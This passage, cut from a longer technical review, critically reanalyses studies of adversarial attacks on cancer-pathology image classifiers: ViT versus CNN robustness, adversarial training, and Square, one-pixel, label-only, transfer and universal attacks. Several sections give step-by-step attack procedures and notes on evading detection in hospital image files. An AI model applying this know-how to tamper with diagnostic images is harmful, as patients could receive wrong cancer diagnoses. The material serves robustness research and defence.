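The stomach network separated the subtypes less well than the kidney network even before the attacks. If the patients' scores for each subtype followed bell curves of equal width, the kidney network's AUROC of 0.960 would put the centres of the curves about 2.5 standard deviations apart, and the stomach network's 0.782 would put them only 1.1 apart. By the same calculation, the weakest attack narrowed the kidney gap by about 0.5 standard deviations and shifted the stomach curves by about 1.5, enough to reverse their order. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the narrower starting gap explains only part of the stomach network's greater loss of accuracy. The study does not isolate the other causes, but the stomach network had about a fifth as many training patients and a harder task.

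Part of the difference comes from how AUROC works with three classes. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used a micro-average, which pools the scores for all subtypes and measures how often a score for a correct subtype is higher than a score for a wrong one. If an attack gave every kidney patient a score of 0.05 for the correct subtype, 0.90 for one wrong subtype and 0.05 for the other, every diagnosis would be wrong, but the correct score would still tie with half of the wrong ones. With ties counted as half a win, the AUROC would be 0.25. The kidney result of 0.429 is therefore closer to complete failure than it looks.

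The stomach task has only two subtypes, so there is no third subtype whose score could tie with another. If the researchers pooled the stomach scores in the same way, an AUROC of 0.000 means that practically every patient's average score was higher for the wrong subtype.

### How much more robust the ViT was

Under the strongest attack, the ViT's kidney AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.827, a far smaller loss than the ResNet's. The p-values for the difference between the two networks were 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01, from the weakest attack to the strongest. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues call the ViT significantly more robust at all three strengths, though 0.06 misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. They also did not correct for running several tests. A simple correction for three tests would lower the cut-off to about 0.017, and only the result for the strongest attack would remain significant.

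Those tests compared five training runs of each network on the same 249 patients. They show that the gap is larger than chance variation between training runs would explain, but not that it would recur in other patients. On stomach slides the p-values were 0.01 or lower at every attack strength. The kidney gap at the highest strength, 0.827 against 0.429, is large enough that the advantage in this experiment is hard to doubt.

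The attacks' success rates do not support an advantage as large as the abstract's description of ViTs as "orders of magnitude more robust", wording that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues had already used in their preprint of March 2022. The researchers applied six attacks to 450 kidney tiles and counted how often the models' answers changed. The table gives the results for the five attacks whose ε limits the change in pixel values. Each cell lists the results for the ResNet, BiT and the ViT in that order.

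| Tiles changed (%): ResNet / BiT / ViT | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 13.3 / 16.4 / 2.2 | 32.7 / 35.6 / 6.4 | 46.0 / 46.0 / 12.9 | 64.2 / 62.0 / 55.1 |
| PGD | 14.4 / 16.2 / 2.2 | 34.7 / 33.8 / 7.3 | 50.2 / 45.6 / 14.4 | 64.0 / 63.3 / 60.9 |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | 12.7 / 19.8 / 2.0 | 29.8 / 43.6 / 6.0 | 44.4 / 56.4 / 12.0 | 52.0 / 58.0 / 55.1 |
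| Square Attack (black-box) | 5.8 / 2.2 / 0.6 | 13.6 / 7.6 / 2.0 | 24.0 / 15.8 / 3.1 | 54.9 / 58.0 / 55.8 |
| AutoAttack | 13.6 / 19.8 / 2.0 | 33.1 / 44.4 / 6.4 | 48.7 / 56.9 / 13.3 | 54.9 / 58.0 / 55.8 |

At the three lower strengths, the ResNet's rate is between 3.5 and about 9 times the ViT's. The highest ratio comes from Square Attack at its lowest strength, which changed the ResNet's classification of 26 tiles and the ViT's classification of three, so a difference of a few tiles would change the ratio a lot. For the white-box attacks, the ratio falls as ε increases, from 6 or more at 0.00025 to about 3.6 at 0.0015.

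The ViT's advantage can also be measured by how much stronger an attack must be to have the same effect. PGD changed the ResNet's classification of 14.4% of tiles at ε = 0.00025, but changing the same share of the ViT's classifications took noise six times as strong (ε = 0.0015).

At ε = 0.1, the gap between the ResNet and the ViT nearly disappeared. PGD changed the classification of 64.0% of tiles for the ResNet and 60.9% for the ViT, and the ViT did slightly worse than the ResNet against three of the five attacks.

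The ViT had more parameters than the ResNet and was pretrained on more images, and either difference might have made it robust. BiT, a CNN that also had more parameters and pretraining images than the ResNet, served as a check. Attacks changed its classifications about as often as the ResNet's. This makes it less likely that size or pretraining alone protected the ViT, although one extra CNN isn't enough to rule that out.

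### An oddity in the AutoAttack results

AutoAttack fooled the ResNet on fewer tiles than PGD at every strength, for example 48.7% against 50.2% at ε = 0.0015. This is puzzling because AutoAttack includes versions of PGD, so it should fool at least as many tiles. No attack in the table fooled more than about 64% of tiles even at ε = 0.1, which is also puzzling because noise that strong should change nearly every answer.

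Both would make sense if the networks had misclassified many of the tiles before the attack. In its published form, AutoAttack skips images that a network already misclassifies, so its success rate cannot exceed the share the network classified correctly before the attack. At ε = 0.1, AutoAttack and Square Attack have identical success rates for each network, as expected if both had reached that limit. PGD can exceed it because it also attacks the misclassified tiles and sometimes changes one wrong answer to another.

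The ceiling would mean that the ResNet classified only about 55% of these tiles correctly. That is compatible with a patient-level AUROC of 0.960, because every tile inherited its slide's label whether or not it contained typical tumour, and averaging 100 tiles cancels many errors. The table would then understate the damage. Of the tiles each model had classified correctly, AutoAttack at ε = 0.0015 would have fooled the ResNet on 89% and the ViT on 24%.

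The article does not explain the discrepancy, and other settings may have contributed to it. AutoAttack took 6.7 seconds per ViT tile, while Square Attack, one of its components, took 30.2 seconds. A full AutoAttack run can be quicker than Square Attack alone if the earlier attacks fool most tiles, but the researchers may also have shortened the run.

Computing time is a small obstacle to these attacks. PGD took 2.5 seconds per ResNet tile, so attacking the 100 tiles that represent a slide in this study would take about four minutes. The fast gradient sign method would take eight seconds for the same 100 tiles, and it changed almost as many tiles as PGD.

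### Training on attacked tiles

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues then retrained the networks on tiles they had attacked with PGD at ε = 0.0015. This adversarial training worked well against the same attack.

| AUROC after adversarial training | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Kidney, ViT | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
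| Stomach, ResNet | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
| Stomach, ViT | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

On kidney slides, the defence lowered the ResNet's AUROC on clean images by 0.006 and raised its AUROC under the strongest attack from 0.429 to 0.932. On stomach slides, the AUROC on clean images fell by 0.028, and the AUROC under the strongest attack rose from 0.000 to 0.595, which is not much better than guessing.

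These results complicate the study's main recommendation, that developers of pathology software should rely on ViTs. On kidney slides, the retrained ResNet had a higher AUROC than either version of the ViT at every attack strength. On clean slides, it scored 0.954, above the retrained ViT and just below the original ViT's 0.958. The retrained ResNet was also better on stomach slides, except under the two stronger attacks, where the retrained ViT was better. For developers willing to retrain, the choice of architecture mattered much less than the retraining. Researchers have since fooled transformer-based pathology models too, which is another reason not to treat the architecture as a defence in itself.

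The ViT looks better when attack success is measured by tile. According to the article, the retrained ViT beat the retrained ResNet in 9 of 24 comparisons. However, the published figures contain 23 comparisons, and the ViT had the lower success rate in 17 of them. It beat both CNNs in nine, so the article's count understates the result. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. At the lowest attack strength, for example, the retrained ResNet was ahead by about one tile in 450.

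Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that adversarial training requires "precise knowledge of the type of attack" that a network will face. Their results only partly support this. The ResNet was retrained only on PGD, but at ε = 0.0015 the success rates of the other four attacks in the earlier table also fell, from 24–49% to 2–7%. The protection carried over to attacks that, like PGD, limit how much each pixel value can change.

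Retraining did not protect against attacks that exceeded that limit. At ε = 0.1, far above the training strength, PGD changed the retrained ResNet's classification of 72.4% of tiles, up from 64.0% before retraining. AdvDrop, which removes fine detail instead of adding noise, also succeeded more often after retraining, except on BiT. At its middle setting, its success rate rose from 67.6% to 75.8% on the ResNet and from 45.1% to 63.8% on the ViT, but fell from 68.4% to 50.2% on BiT.

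The AdvDrop success rates may be too low. On the original ResNet, the rate fell from 68.7% to 55.8% as the permitted loss of detail grew. A looser limit allows every change that a tighter one does, so the attack was evidently not finding the most damaging changes.

### Dual batch normalisation

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images. Dual batch normalisation is meant to prevent this. It builds on batch normalisation, which most CNNs already use. During training, a CNN processes images in batches. After a convolution, the batch normalisation layer subtracts the batch average from each filter's outputs and divides by their spread. It then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another. After training, the layer uses the averages and spreads stored during training, so one patient's result does not depend on the other patients in the batch.

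Attacked images produce different averages and spreads from clean ones, so when a network trains on both, each batch normalisation layer has to use a compromise between the two. Dual batch normalisation uses two sets of these layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shares all the convolutional filters.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, tested the method with ResNet-50s on chest X-rays, knee MRI scans and CT images of lung tumours. Each training step went as follows:

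1. Take a batch of 64 images and make an attacked copy of each with ten steps of PGD, at ε = 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Run the clean images through the network with the first set of normalisation layers, and the attacked copies with the second.
3. Add the two losses and adjust the network to reduce the total.

Ordinary adversarial training clearly lowered the AUROC on the two smaller collections, of 3,081 knee images and 6,691 lung images, but did less harm on the collection of 191,027 chest X-rays. Han and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the three between a normally trained network and one trained adversarially with dual batch normalisation. They attribute the loss under ordinary adversarial training to a flattening of the loss function around each image, which blunts attacks but can also erase real differences between classes. In a network with a single set of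 normalisation layers, roughly the first 35 layers carried much the same information, as if the network had become shallower. This did not happen when clean images passed through a network with dual batch normalisation.

The method also improved saliency maps. Six radiologists rated, from 0 to 5, how well the maps pointed to the disease. For X-rays, the mean rating was 0.57 with a normal network, 2.20 after ordinary adversarial training and 2.69 with dual batch normalisation.

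The method brought no gain on kidney slides. Its clean AUROC was 0.946, against 0.954 for ordinary adversarial training, and varied more between runs. Under attack, it protected the ResNet well, but no better than ordinary adversarial training. There was little to improve, since ordinary adversarial training had lowered the clean AUROC by only 0.006. The stomach task would have been a fairer test of Han and colleagues' finding, because the loss was larger and the training set smaller, but the article reports no result for it.

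Someone also has to choose which set of layers will process each new slide, but a hospital does not know which slides an attacker has altered. The clean set preserves accuracy, but it was trained only on clean images. If the software always uses the other set, the hospital loses the benefit of having two.

### Gradients and features

Small gradients are less useful to an attacker, and Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the ViT's gradients were consistently smaller than the ResNet's. They also compared the features that each network computes just before its final answer, 2,048 numbers per tile for the ResNet and 768 for the ViT. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to reduce each tile's features to a point in two dimensions.

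In the clean images of both kidney and stomach cancer, the ViT's points formed tighter clusters for each subtype than the ResNet's, and the centres of the clusters lay further apart. After the attack, the ResNet's clusters mostly disappeared, while the ViT's kept more of their structure. The researchers conclude that robustness is associated with better separation of the classes.

The comparison of clean images is the more informative of the two, because an attacker has to move a tile further to get it from one cluster to the other when the clusters lie further apart relative to their width. The comparison after the attack adds less. The final classification depends on these same features, so an attack that leaves most of the ViT's classifications unchanged will also tend to leave its clusters in place.

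The clean comparison also has weaknesses. The plots used 150 of the highest-scoring tiles, which are the easiest to classify, and two dimensions can hide much of the structure in the original 2,048. The ViT also separated the classes more clearly without classifying patients any better, which is puzzling. With only one ViT in the comparison, some other difference between the networks could explain both the separation and the robustness.

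### Whether anyone would see the noise

The claim that these attacks are invisible rests partly on a small experiment. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues attacked three kidney tiles at 50 strengths each, between 0 and 0.5, and showed the resulting images to one doctor, who did not know the strengths and said whether any noise was visible. They fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the visibility threshold, which was 0.19 for noise computed on the ResNet and 0.13 for noise computed on the ViT.

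A test with one observer and three tiles can't show how much the threshold varies between people, tissues or screens. A threshold read from such a curve normally marks the strength at which the observer notices noise half the time, so the observer would sometimes notice weaker noise too. These limitations don't undermine the claim for the low-strength attacks, because noise at 0.0015 is more than 100 times weaker than the ResNet threshold.

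The ViT lost its advantage at ε = 0.1. The researchers gave this result potentially low practical relevance because 0.1 is "at the threshold for human perception". But by their own measurements, 0.1 is below the threshold for both networks, and only about half the threshold for the ResNet. Someone looking for tampering might well notice the perturbation, but this experiment gives no reason to assume that a busy pathologist would.

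### What happens when the image is saved

The article does not state the scale of its pixel values, but 0 to 1 is the most likely. On a scale from 0 to 255, even the strongest noise in the visibility test would have been half a grey level, which nobody could see, yet the doctor saw noise at 0.19. The earlier study by Han and colleagues, which shares several authors with the 2022 article and is cited there for its range of strengths, scaled images from 0 to 1. The 2022 article's scale is still not certain, because the researchers might have applied ε after the second rescaling that some programs use. With the usual settings for that step, an ε of 0.0015 would be less than a tenth of a grey level.

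If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, the noise is 0.38 of a grey level, so the rounding in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase it. For example, a value of 143 that the attack raised to 143.38 would be rounded back to 143. All the AUROC losses in the first table come from perturbations that this rounding would remove.

An attacker would have to change the numbers in the computer's memory to use these attacks as they stand, and anyone with that much control over the software could probably change the diagnosis directly.

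Rounding is still a poor defence, because the attacker can compute noise in whole grey levels. Changing 38% of the values by one level produces the same total change as changing all of them by 0.38. In a colour tile of 512 by 512 pixels, which has 786,432 values, that is about 300,000 values. In the linear model of the previous section, this would affect the score more than changing every value by 0.38 if the attacker picked the values with the largest gradients. Foote and colleagues fooled their breast tumour classifier on every tile with changes that round to a single grey level, so attacks of this size can work on a pathology CNN.

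Other steps could disrupt the noise more. Scanners usually compress whole-slide images with JPEG, which alters many values by more than one level. The Macenko method then recalculates the colours of each tile. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues attacked tiles that had already been prepared, so their results don't show how much of a perturbation added to the original scan would reach the network.

An attacker who replaces image files and wants to go unnoticed would need a perturbation of at least one grey level (0.0039) but below the point where people begin to see the noise, around 0.13 to 0.19. The study has one measurement in that range, at ε = 0.1, where PGD changed the ViT's predictions nearly as often as the ResNet's.

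## Black-box attacks: queries and substitute models

An outsider will rarely have the weights of a commercial pathology classifier, and PGD and most of the other attacks on the kidney and stomach tiles need them. Without the weights, an attacker can either query the classifier with altered tiles and keep the alterations that help, or compute a perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the classifier.

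A query attack requires no training data or knowledge of the network's design, but the attacker must be able to submit many versions of the same tile and read the result each time. An attack built on a substitute model can work without querying the target, but it requires labelled tissue images, and an attacker who can't query the target can't check beforehand whether the perturbation will work on it.

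### Square Attack

The most obvious use of queries is to estimate the gradient. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, notes the change in the score, and repeats this for every other value. One gradient for a colour tile of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150,000 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Shortcuts exist, but *FP-ZOO* notes that even an attack that uses several of them may need hundreds of thousands of queries.

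Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, avoided gradients altogether. Their method makes random changes and keeps those that help. Under a limit of ε on each pixel value, it works as follows:

1. The attacker covers the tile with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, each of the three colours moves up or down by ε at random.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position. The first squares cover 5% of the tile, or about 50 by 50 pixels.
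3. For each colour, the attacker picks a direction at random and sets every value in the square to the original value plus ε or minus ε, cutting off anything beyond black or white.
4. The attacker queries the network. If the correct class's lead over its closest rival has shrunk, the square stays. Otherwise the attacker undoes it.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the answer changes or the queries run out. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the area of the squares halves at eight fixed points, so the last ones measure only 3 by 3 pixels.

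Squares work well against CNNs because a change affects a convolutional filter's output most when it fills the filter's whole window. If the filter measures 3 by 3 pixels and the attacker changes 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square fills the window at 16 positions, a 3 by 12 strip fills it at 10, and 36 scattered pixels usually fill it at none.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the design on a ResNet-50 that classified everyday photographs. They set ε to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 grey levels. Square Attack succeeded on every photograph that the network had classified correctly, with a mean of 73 queries and a median of 11. Using scattered pixels instead of squares raised the mean to 339, and starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the median to 26.

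An ε of 0.05 is more than 30 times the "high" strength in the kidney experiment. At that lower strength, Square Attack fooled the ResNet about half as often as PGD did, and the ViT about a fifth as often. The larger gap on the ViT is consistent with square perturbations working better against convolutions than against attention, but it is based on about 14 tiles.

Attacks that don't use gradients can work better than those that do. Some defences leave a network with gradients that point in unhelpful directions, so PGD fails even though damaging perturbations exist. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ attacks, but they limited the perturbation's L2 norm instead. At a limit of 2.5, PGD with 100 random restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. This is why AutoAttack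 includes a black-box method even though its users usually have the network's weights.

### One-pixel attacks on a mitosis detector

In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) changed a single pixel by as much as they liked, whereas Square Attack changes nearly every pixel slightly. They attacked an IBM network that detects mitoses, or dividing cells, which pathologists count to judge how fast a breast tumour is growing. The network, a modified ResNet-50, takes tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and returns a score from 0 (normal) to 1 (mitosis). The researchers ran a copy of it themselves but used only its scores, as an outsider would. They attacked only clear cases: mitosis tiles that scored at least 0.9 and normal tiles that scored at most 0.1.

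They searched for the pixel with differential evolution, a method that improves a whole population of candidates at once. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. To hide a mitosis, the search ran like this:

1. It spread 200 candidates evenly over all positions and colours, and queried the network once for each.
2. For each candidate, it built a rival by taking the best candidate so far and adding half the difference between two others. If the best had a blue value of 40 and the two others had 0 and 60, the new blue value would be 40 + 0.5 × (0 − 60) = 10.
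3. Each of the rival's five numbers came from this mixture with a probability of about 70%, and otherwise from the candidate it was challenging.
4. It queried the network again. If the rival gave a lower mitosis score, it replaced the candidate.
5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 for up to 100 rounds, and stopped early if all the candidates had nearly the same score.

The search took 44 rounds on average for mitosis tiles. With 200 queries per round and 200 for the starting population, that comes to about 9,000 queries per tile. An attacker would need about 900,000 queries for the 100 tiles that represented a slide in the kidney study.

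Korpihalkola and colleagues report success rates of 91% for hiding a mitosis and 84% for faking one. Both percentages exclude searches that stopped right after the starting population, but the table includes them.

| | Hiding a mitosis | Faking a mitosis |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles attacked | 5,343 | 80,725 |
| Searches that stopped at once | 1,594 | 80,520 |
| Searches that continued | 3,749 | 205 |
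| Reported changes of answer (score crossed 0.5) | 3,407 | 173 |
| As a share of searches that continued | 91% | 84% |
| As a share of all tiles attacked | 64% | 0.2% |

The searches that stopped immediately were failures and should be counted in the total. They changed the score by an average of only 0.06 for mitosis tiles and 0.001 for normal ones. The researchers tried a lower tolerance to keep searches from stopping so early, but it did not help.

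The figure of 173 successes is also doubtful. After the attack, the 205 normal tiles had a median score of 0.31 and a mean of 0.36, both too low for 173 of them to have crossed 0.5. The 173 may be the tiles that stayed below 0.5, which would leave 32 successes, but this is a guess. Either way, the attack rarely made the network detect a mitosis in normal tissue.

Changing one pixel hid the mitosis in 64% of tiles. Korpihalkola and colleagues suggest that the network looks for large dark blobs. This would explain why hiding a mitosis was easier than producing a false detection, since one bright pixel may be enough to disrupt a blob but one dark pixel can't create one.

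The small tiles also helped the attack, because one pixel is 1 in 4,096 in these tiles, compared with 1 in 50,176 in a tile of 224 by 224. In 2,214 of the attacks on mitosis tiles, the pixel was pure yellow, which stands out in pink and purple tissue. The researchers concede that such pixels are easy to detect and should be easy to defend against. They worked with PNG files, which preserve every pixel exactly. The JPEG compression that scanners usually apply would probably blur a lone yellow pixel into its surroundings, and the study did not test whether the attack would survive that.

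### Making the pixel less conspicuous

In 2021, Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen, in *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, tried to disguise the pixel. They attacked the same detector, but the search now minimised a weighted sum:

cost = 0.6 × mitosis score + 0.4 × colour difference

The colour difference is the root-mean-square gap between the pixel's red, green and blue values and the averages of its eight neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the neighbours average a purple of (110, 70, 130) on the scale from 0 to 255, a pure yellow pixel has a colour difference of 0.61 and a brown one of (100, 100, 0) has 0.30. Yellow adds 0.12 more than brown to the total that the search minimises, so the search will select yellow only if it lowers the mitosis score by at least 0.20 more than brown does. The most successful pixels were brown.

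The disguise made the attack much weaker. When the researchers ran it on 1,771 mitosis tiles, the median score fell only from 0.98 to 0.94. The published percentiles imply that between 10% and 20% of the tiles fell below 0.5, compared with 64% in the first study. The researchers also tried to raise the scores of 2,849 normal tiles, giving the network's score a weight of 0.7, but none scored above 0.43.

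The colour requirement may not be the only reason for the drop. The new search had more candidates (1,500) but ran for at most 20 rounds, so it may sometimes have stopped too early. It could still use up to about 31,500 queries per tile. The researchers did not show the altered tiles to independent observers, so it is unknown how noticeable the brown pixels are.

### Attacks that see only the answer

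Both Square Attack and the one-pixel search need a numerical score, and some products don't display one. Galen Second Read, for example, either alerts the pathologist or doesn't. An attacker who sees only the final answer can't tell whether a small change to the image has helped, because most small changes don't change the answer.

Label-only attacks start with a perturbation large enough to change the classifier's answer, then shrink it. The attacker chooses a direction, up or down, for each pixel value and finds how far the values must move before the answer changes. The attacker then reverses the directions for a block of pixels. If the answer now changes at a shorter distance, the attacker keeps the reversal and tries another block. The attack succeeds once the distance is within ε.

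*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts the number of queries needed at thousands for label-only attacks and dozens for the best attacks that use scores. That gap has since narrowed. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose the starting pattern based on the image's mixture of coarse and fine detail, whereas earlier attacks began with random noise or a uniform shift. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 200 everyday photographs at an ε of 0.05, the setting in which Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries. Their attack succeeded on 66% of the photographs with a limit of 100 queries each. With a limit of 3,000, it succeeded on all of them, using a median of 39 queries and an average of 180.

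Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services at the same ε. One version of their method succeeded on 75% to 100% of the images, depending on the service, with about 20 queries each. Hiding the scores therefore offers little protection if a service does not limit queries.

A slide classifier should be harder to attack than these services. The networks in these tests had many classes, so an attack could succeed by producing any of many wrong answers, while a cancer detector has only one wrong answer for each slide. If the software reports only a result for the whole slide, the attacker must also submit a whole slide for each query, and the operator may limit how many it accepts. None of these studies measured how many queries an attack on such a system would take.

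### Substitute models

An attacker who can make few or no queries can build a substitute model, and one way is to train it on labels obtained by querying the target. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) describes an early experiment by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, who sent images to a commercial service and trained a network on the labels it returned. Over 84% of the perturbations they computed on this substitute also misled the service. The substitute can be reused to attack new images, whereas Square Attack needs new queries for each image.

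In the other version, the attacker trains a substitute model on public data and never queries the target. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) studied this case in three kinds of medical image. The pathology part used PatchCamelyon, a public collection of 327,680 tiles from lymph node slides, each labelled by whether its centre contains metastatic cancer.

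The two CNNs were Inception-v3, which applies filters of several sizes side by side, and DenseNet-121, which feeds each layer's output into many later layers. The researchers split the training tiles by patient into two halves of 147,456 tiles each. They trained the target on one half and the substitutes on either the same half or the other. They then computed perturbations on the substitutes with the fast gradient sign method and with 20 steps of PGD, and added these perturbations to the 32,768 test tiles.

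Their main experiments used an ε of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about 2.6 grey levels. Unlike the perturbations in the kidney study, these are large enough to survive rounding in an ordinary image file. The researchers judged by eye that the perturbations were almost imperceptible on pathology tiles.

The table shows the target's AUROC when all the networks started from random weights. Each value is an average over both attacks and both target architectures.

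| Substitute network | Target's AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same training tiles | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, different patients | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, same training tiles | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, different patients | 0.74 |

As a control, Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the positions of the perturbation values and added them again. The AUROC stayed at 0.87, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern, not the amount of noise.

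Attacks built on a substitute model that almost exactly copied the target's architecture and training pushed the target's AUROC below 0.5, even though the attacker never used the target itself. When the substitute was trained on different patients or had a different architecture, the AUROC fell less than half as far. When both differed, the AUROC was 0.74, so a random cancer-free tile still scored higher than a random cancer tile 26% of the time, twice as often as without an attack.

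Private data hinders the attacker because a network's decision boundary, which separates the images it classifies as cancer from those it classifies as benign, depends on its training examples. A perturbation moves an image just across the substitute's boundary. If the target was trained on other patients' slides, its boundary differs, and the same perturbation may be too small or in the wrong direction to cross it. In this experiment, the two halves were drawn at random from the same collection. A hospital's own slides would differ more from public ones in staining and scanning, so private data might protect the target more in practice.

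However, keeping data private doesn't force the attacker to collect an enormous set of tiles. When Bortsova and colleagues halved the substitute's training data to 73,728 tiles from different patients, its attacks on pathology targets worked slightly better, reducing AUROC to 0.65 for targets with the same architecture as the substitute and 0.71 for those with a different one. On eye and chest images, the smaller training set made the attacks weaker.

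A stronger white-box attack doesn't necessarily transfer better. In Bortsova and colleagues' results for individual networks, PGD noise computed on a DenseNet-121 left an Inception-v3 trained on the same tiles with an AUROC of 0.75 at an ε of both 0.02 and 0.06. The one-step method reduced the AUROC further, to 0.72 at an ε of 0.02 and 0.60 at 0.06. A likely reason is that PGD's extra steps fit the noise to details that only the substitute has.

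### Shared pretraining

Developers of medical CNNs commonly start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, rather than with random weights, and then train it further on medical images. Bortsova and colleagues suspected that this would help attackers, because two networks with the same starting point should retain some of the same features. If so, their decision boundaries should lie closer together, and a perturbation that crosses one boundary should be more likely to cross the other.

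The table compares pairs in which the target and substitute both started from random weights with pairs in which both started from ImageNet weights. All the networks in a column were trained on the same medical images.

| Target's AUROC | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
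| Random start, different architecture | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet start, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet start, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet start, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Shared pretraining made the attack far more effective on eye photographs and clearly more effective on chest X-rays, but less effective on lymph node tiles. Bortsova and colleagues point out that this order matches the benefit of pretraining, which raised the clean AUROC by 0.08 on eye photographs, by 0.03 on X-rays and not at all on lymph node tiles. If pretraining doesn't help with the task, the network probably keeps little of what it learned from the pretraining photographs, so the shared start gives the attacker little to exploit.

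That would explain a lack of effect in pathology, but not why pretrained pairs were harder to attack. The results for one architecture, DenseNet-121, may partly explain this. A DenseNet-121 target was much easier to fool when the substitute, also a DenseNet-121, had been initialised in the same way. PGD reduced the AUROC of a randomly initialised target to 0.34 with a randomly initialised substitute, but only to 0.73 with one pretrained on ImageNet.

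PGD also worked better against a pretrained DenseNet-121 when the substitute was pretrained, with an AUROC of 0.54 compared with 0.76 for a randomly initialised substitute. For Inception-v3, the substitute's initialisation made little difference, and the pretrained target was harder to fool than the randomly initialised one. With only two architectures, it is hard to say which pattern is typical.

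Pretraining helped the attacker slightly when the target had little training data. Bortsova and colleagues trained pathology targets on 14,892 tiles and attacked them with substitutes of the same architecture trained on 147,456 tiles from different patients. The attacks lowered the targets' AUROC from 0.79 to 0.73 when both networks were pretrained, and from 0.81 to 0.78 when both were randomly initialised. Both drops were small, so a target trained on a small private collection was hard to attack with a substitute, with or without pretraining.

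The researchers advise developers of at-risk systems to disclose less about the systems' design and to rely less on standard architectures, public data and pretraining. Their results for pathology CNNs support the advice about data and architecture much more strongly than the advice about pretraining.

### Transfer tests from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies test transfer to pathology CNNs. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer among four CNNs on four medical collections, including PathMNIST, which has nine classes of tissue. It reports average success rates of 75.5% to 79.0% on CNNs other than the one used to compute the perturbations. But the networks had ImageNet weights and no further training on the medical images, and the study counted every image misclassified after the attack as a success. Random guessing among nine classes is wrong about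 89% of the time even without an attack. The success rates also hardly changed when ε rose 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255, which suggests that most of the errors had little to do with the perturbations.

*Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025) is more informative because its networks were trained on pathology images. Perturbations transferred from other models lowered performance by about 25–30% in networks trained with an earlier method, and by 3–4% in networks trained with the paper's adversarial training method.

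Neither study covers classifiers built on a public, frozen feature extractor. An attacker can compute exact gradients through the public part, so the perturbation only has to transfer across the small part that differs. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* reports one fixed pattern that also works across different foundation models.

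## One noise pattern for many images and models, including vision transformers

Most of the attacks described so far compute new noise for every tile. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes once and can then add to almost any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined it by two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

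Here v is the pattern, x is an image drawn at random and k(x) is the network's answer for that image. ‖v‖ is the size of the pattern, and ξ is its upper limit, like ε. The pattern may fail on a share δ of images, so with δ = 0.1 it must change the answer on at least 90% of them. The definition compares the network's answers with and without the pattern, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct labels.

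To find v, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues went through a set of images several times. Whenever the current pattern failed to change the answer for an image, they computed the smallest extra change that would, added it to the pattern and cut the result back to the limit. With a limit of 10 grey levels, the patterns fooled six CNNs on 78% to 94% of everyday photographs not used to compute them. A pattern computed on VGG-19, one of the six, also fooled each of the others on more than half of the photographs.

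### Why one pattern can serve for every patient

In a linear network, each pixel value has the same weight for every tile, so the most damaging perturbation is also the same. A perturbation that lowers the tumour logit by 2.26 on one tile, as in the earlier example, lowers it by 2.26 on every tile, except where pixel values are clipped at black or white. In a real CNN, gradients differ between tiles, so a shared pattern works only to the extent that the gradients are similar.

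In the linear case, the pattern leaves the AUROC unchanged, because lowering every logit by the same amount does not change how the tiles rank. Tests of a cancer detector against universal patterns should therefore also report its sensitivity at a fixed threshold. Foote and colleagues computed a one-directional pattern of this kind, which only hid tumours.

An attacker can compute a universal noise pattern from public tiles before the patient's biopsy takes place, whereas an ordinary attack can't begin until the attacker has the patient's image. Whoever later adds the pattern to the scans needs no knowledge of the patient, the diagnosis or the network.

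### A pattern that scrambles features

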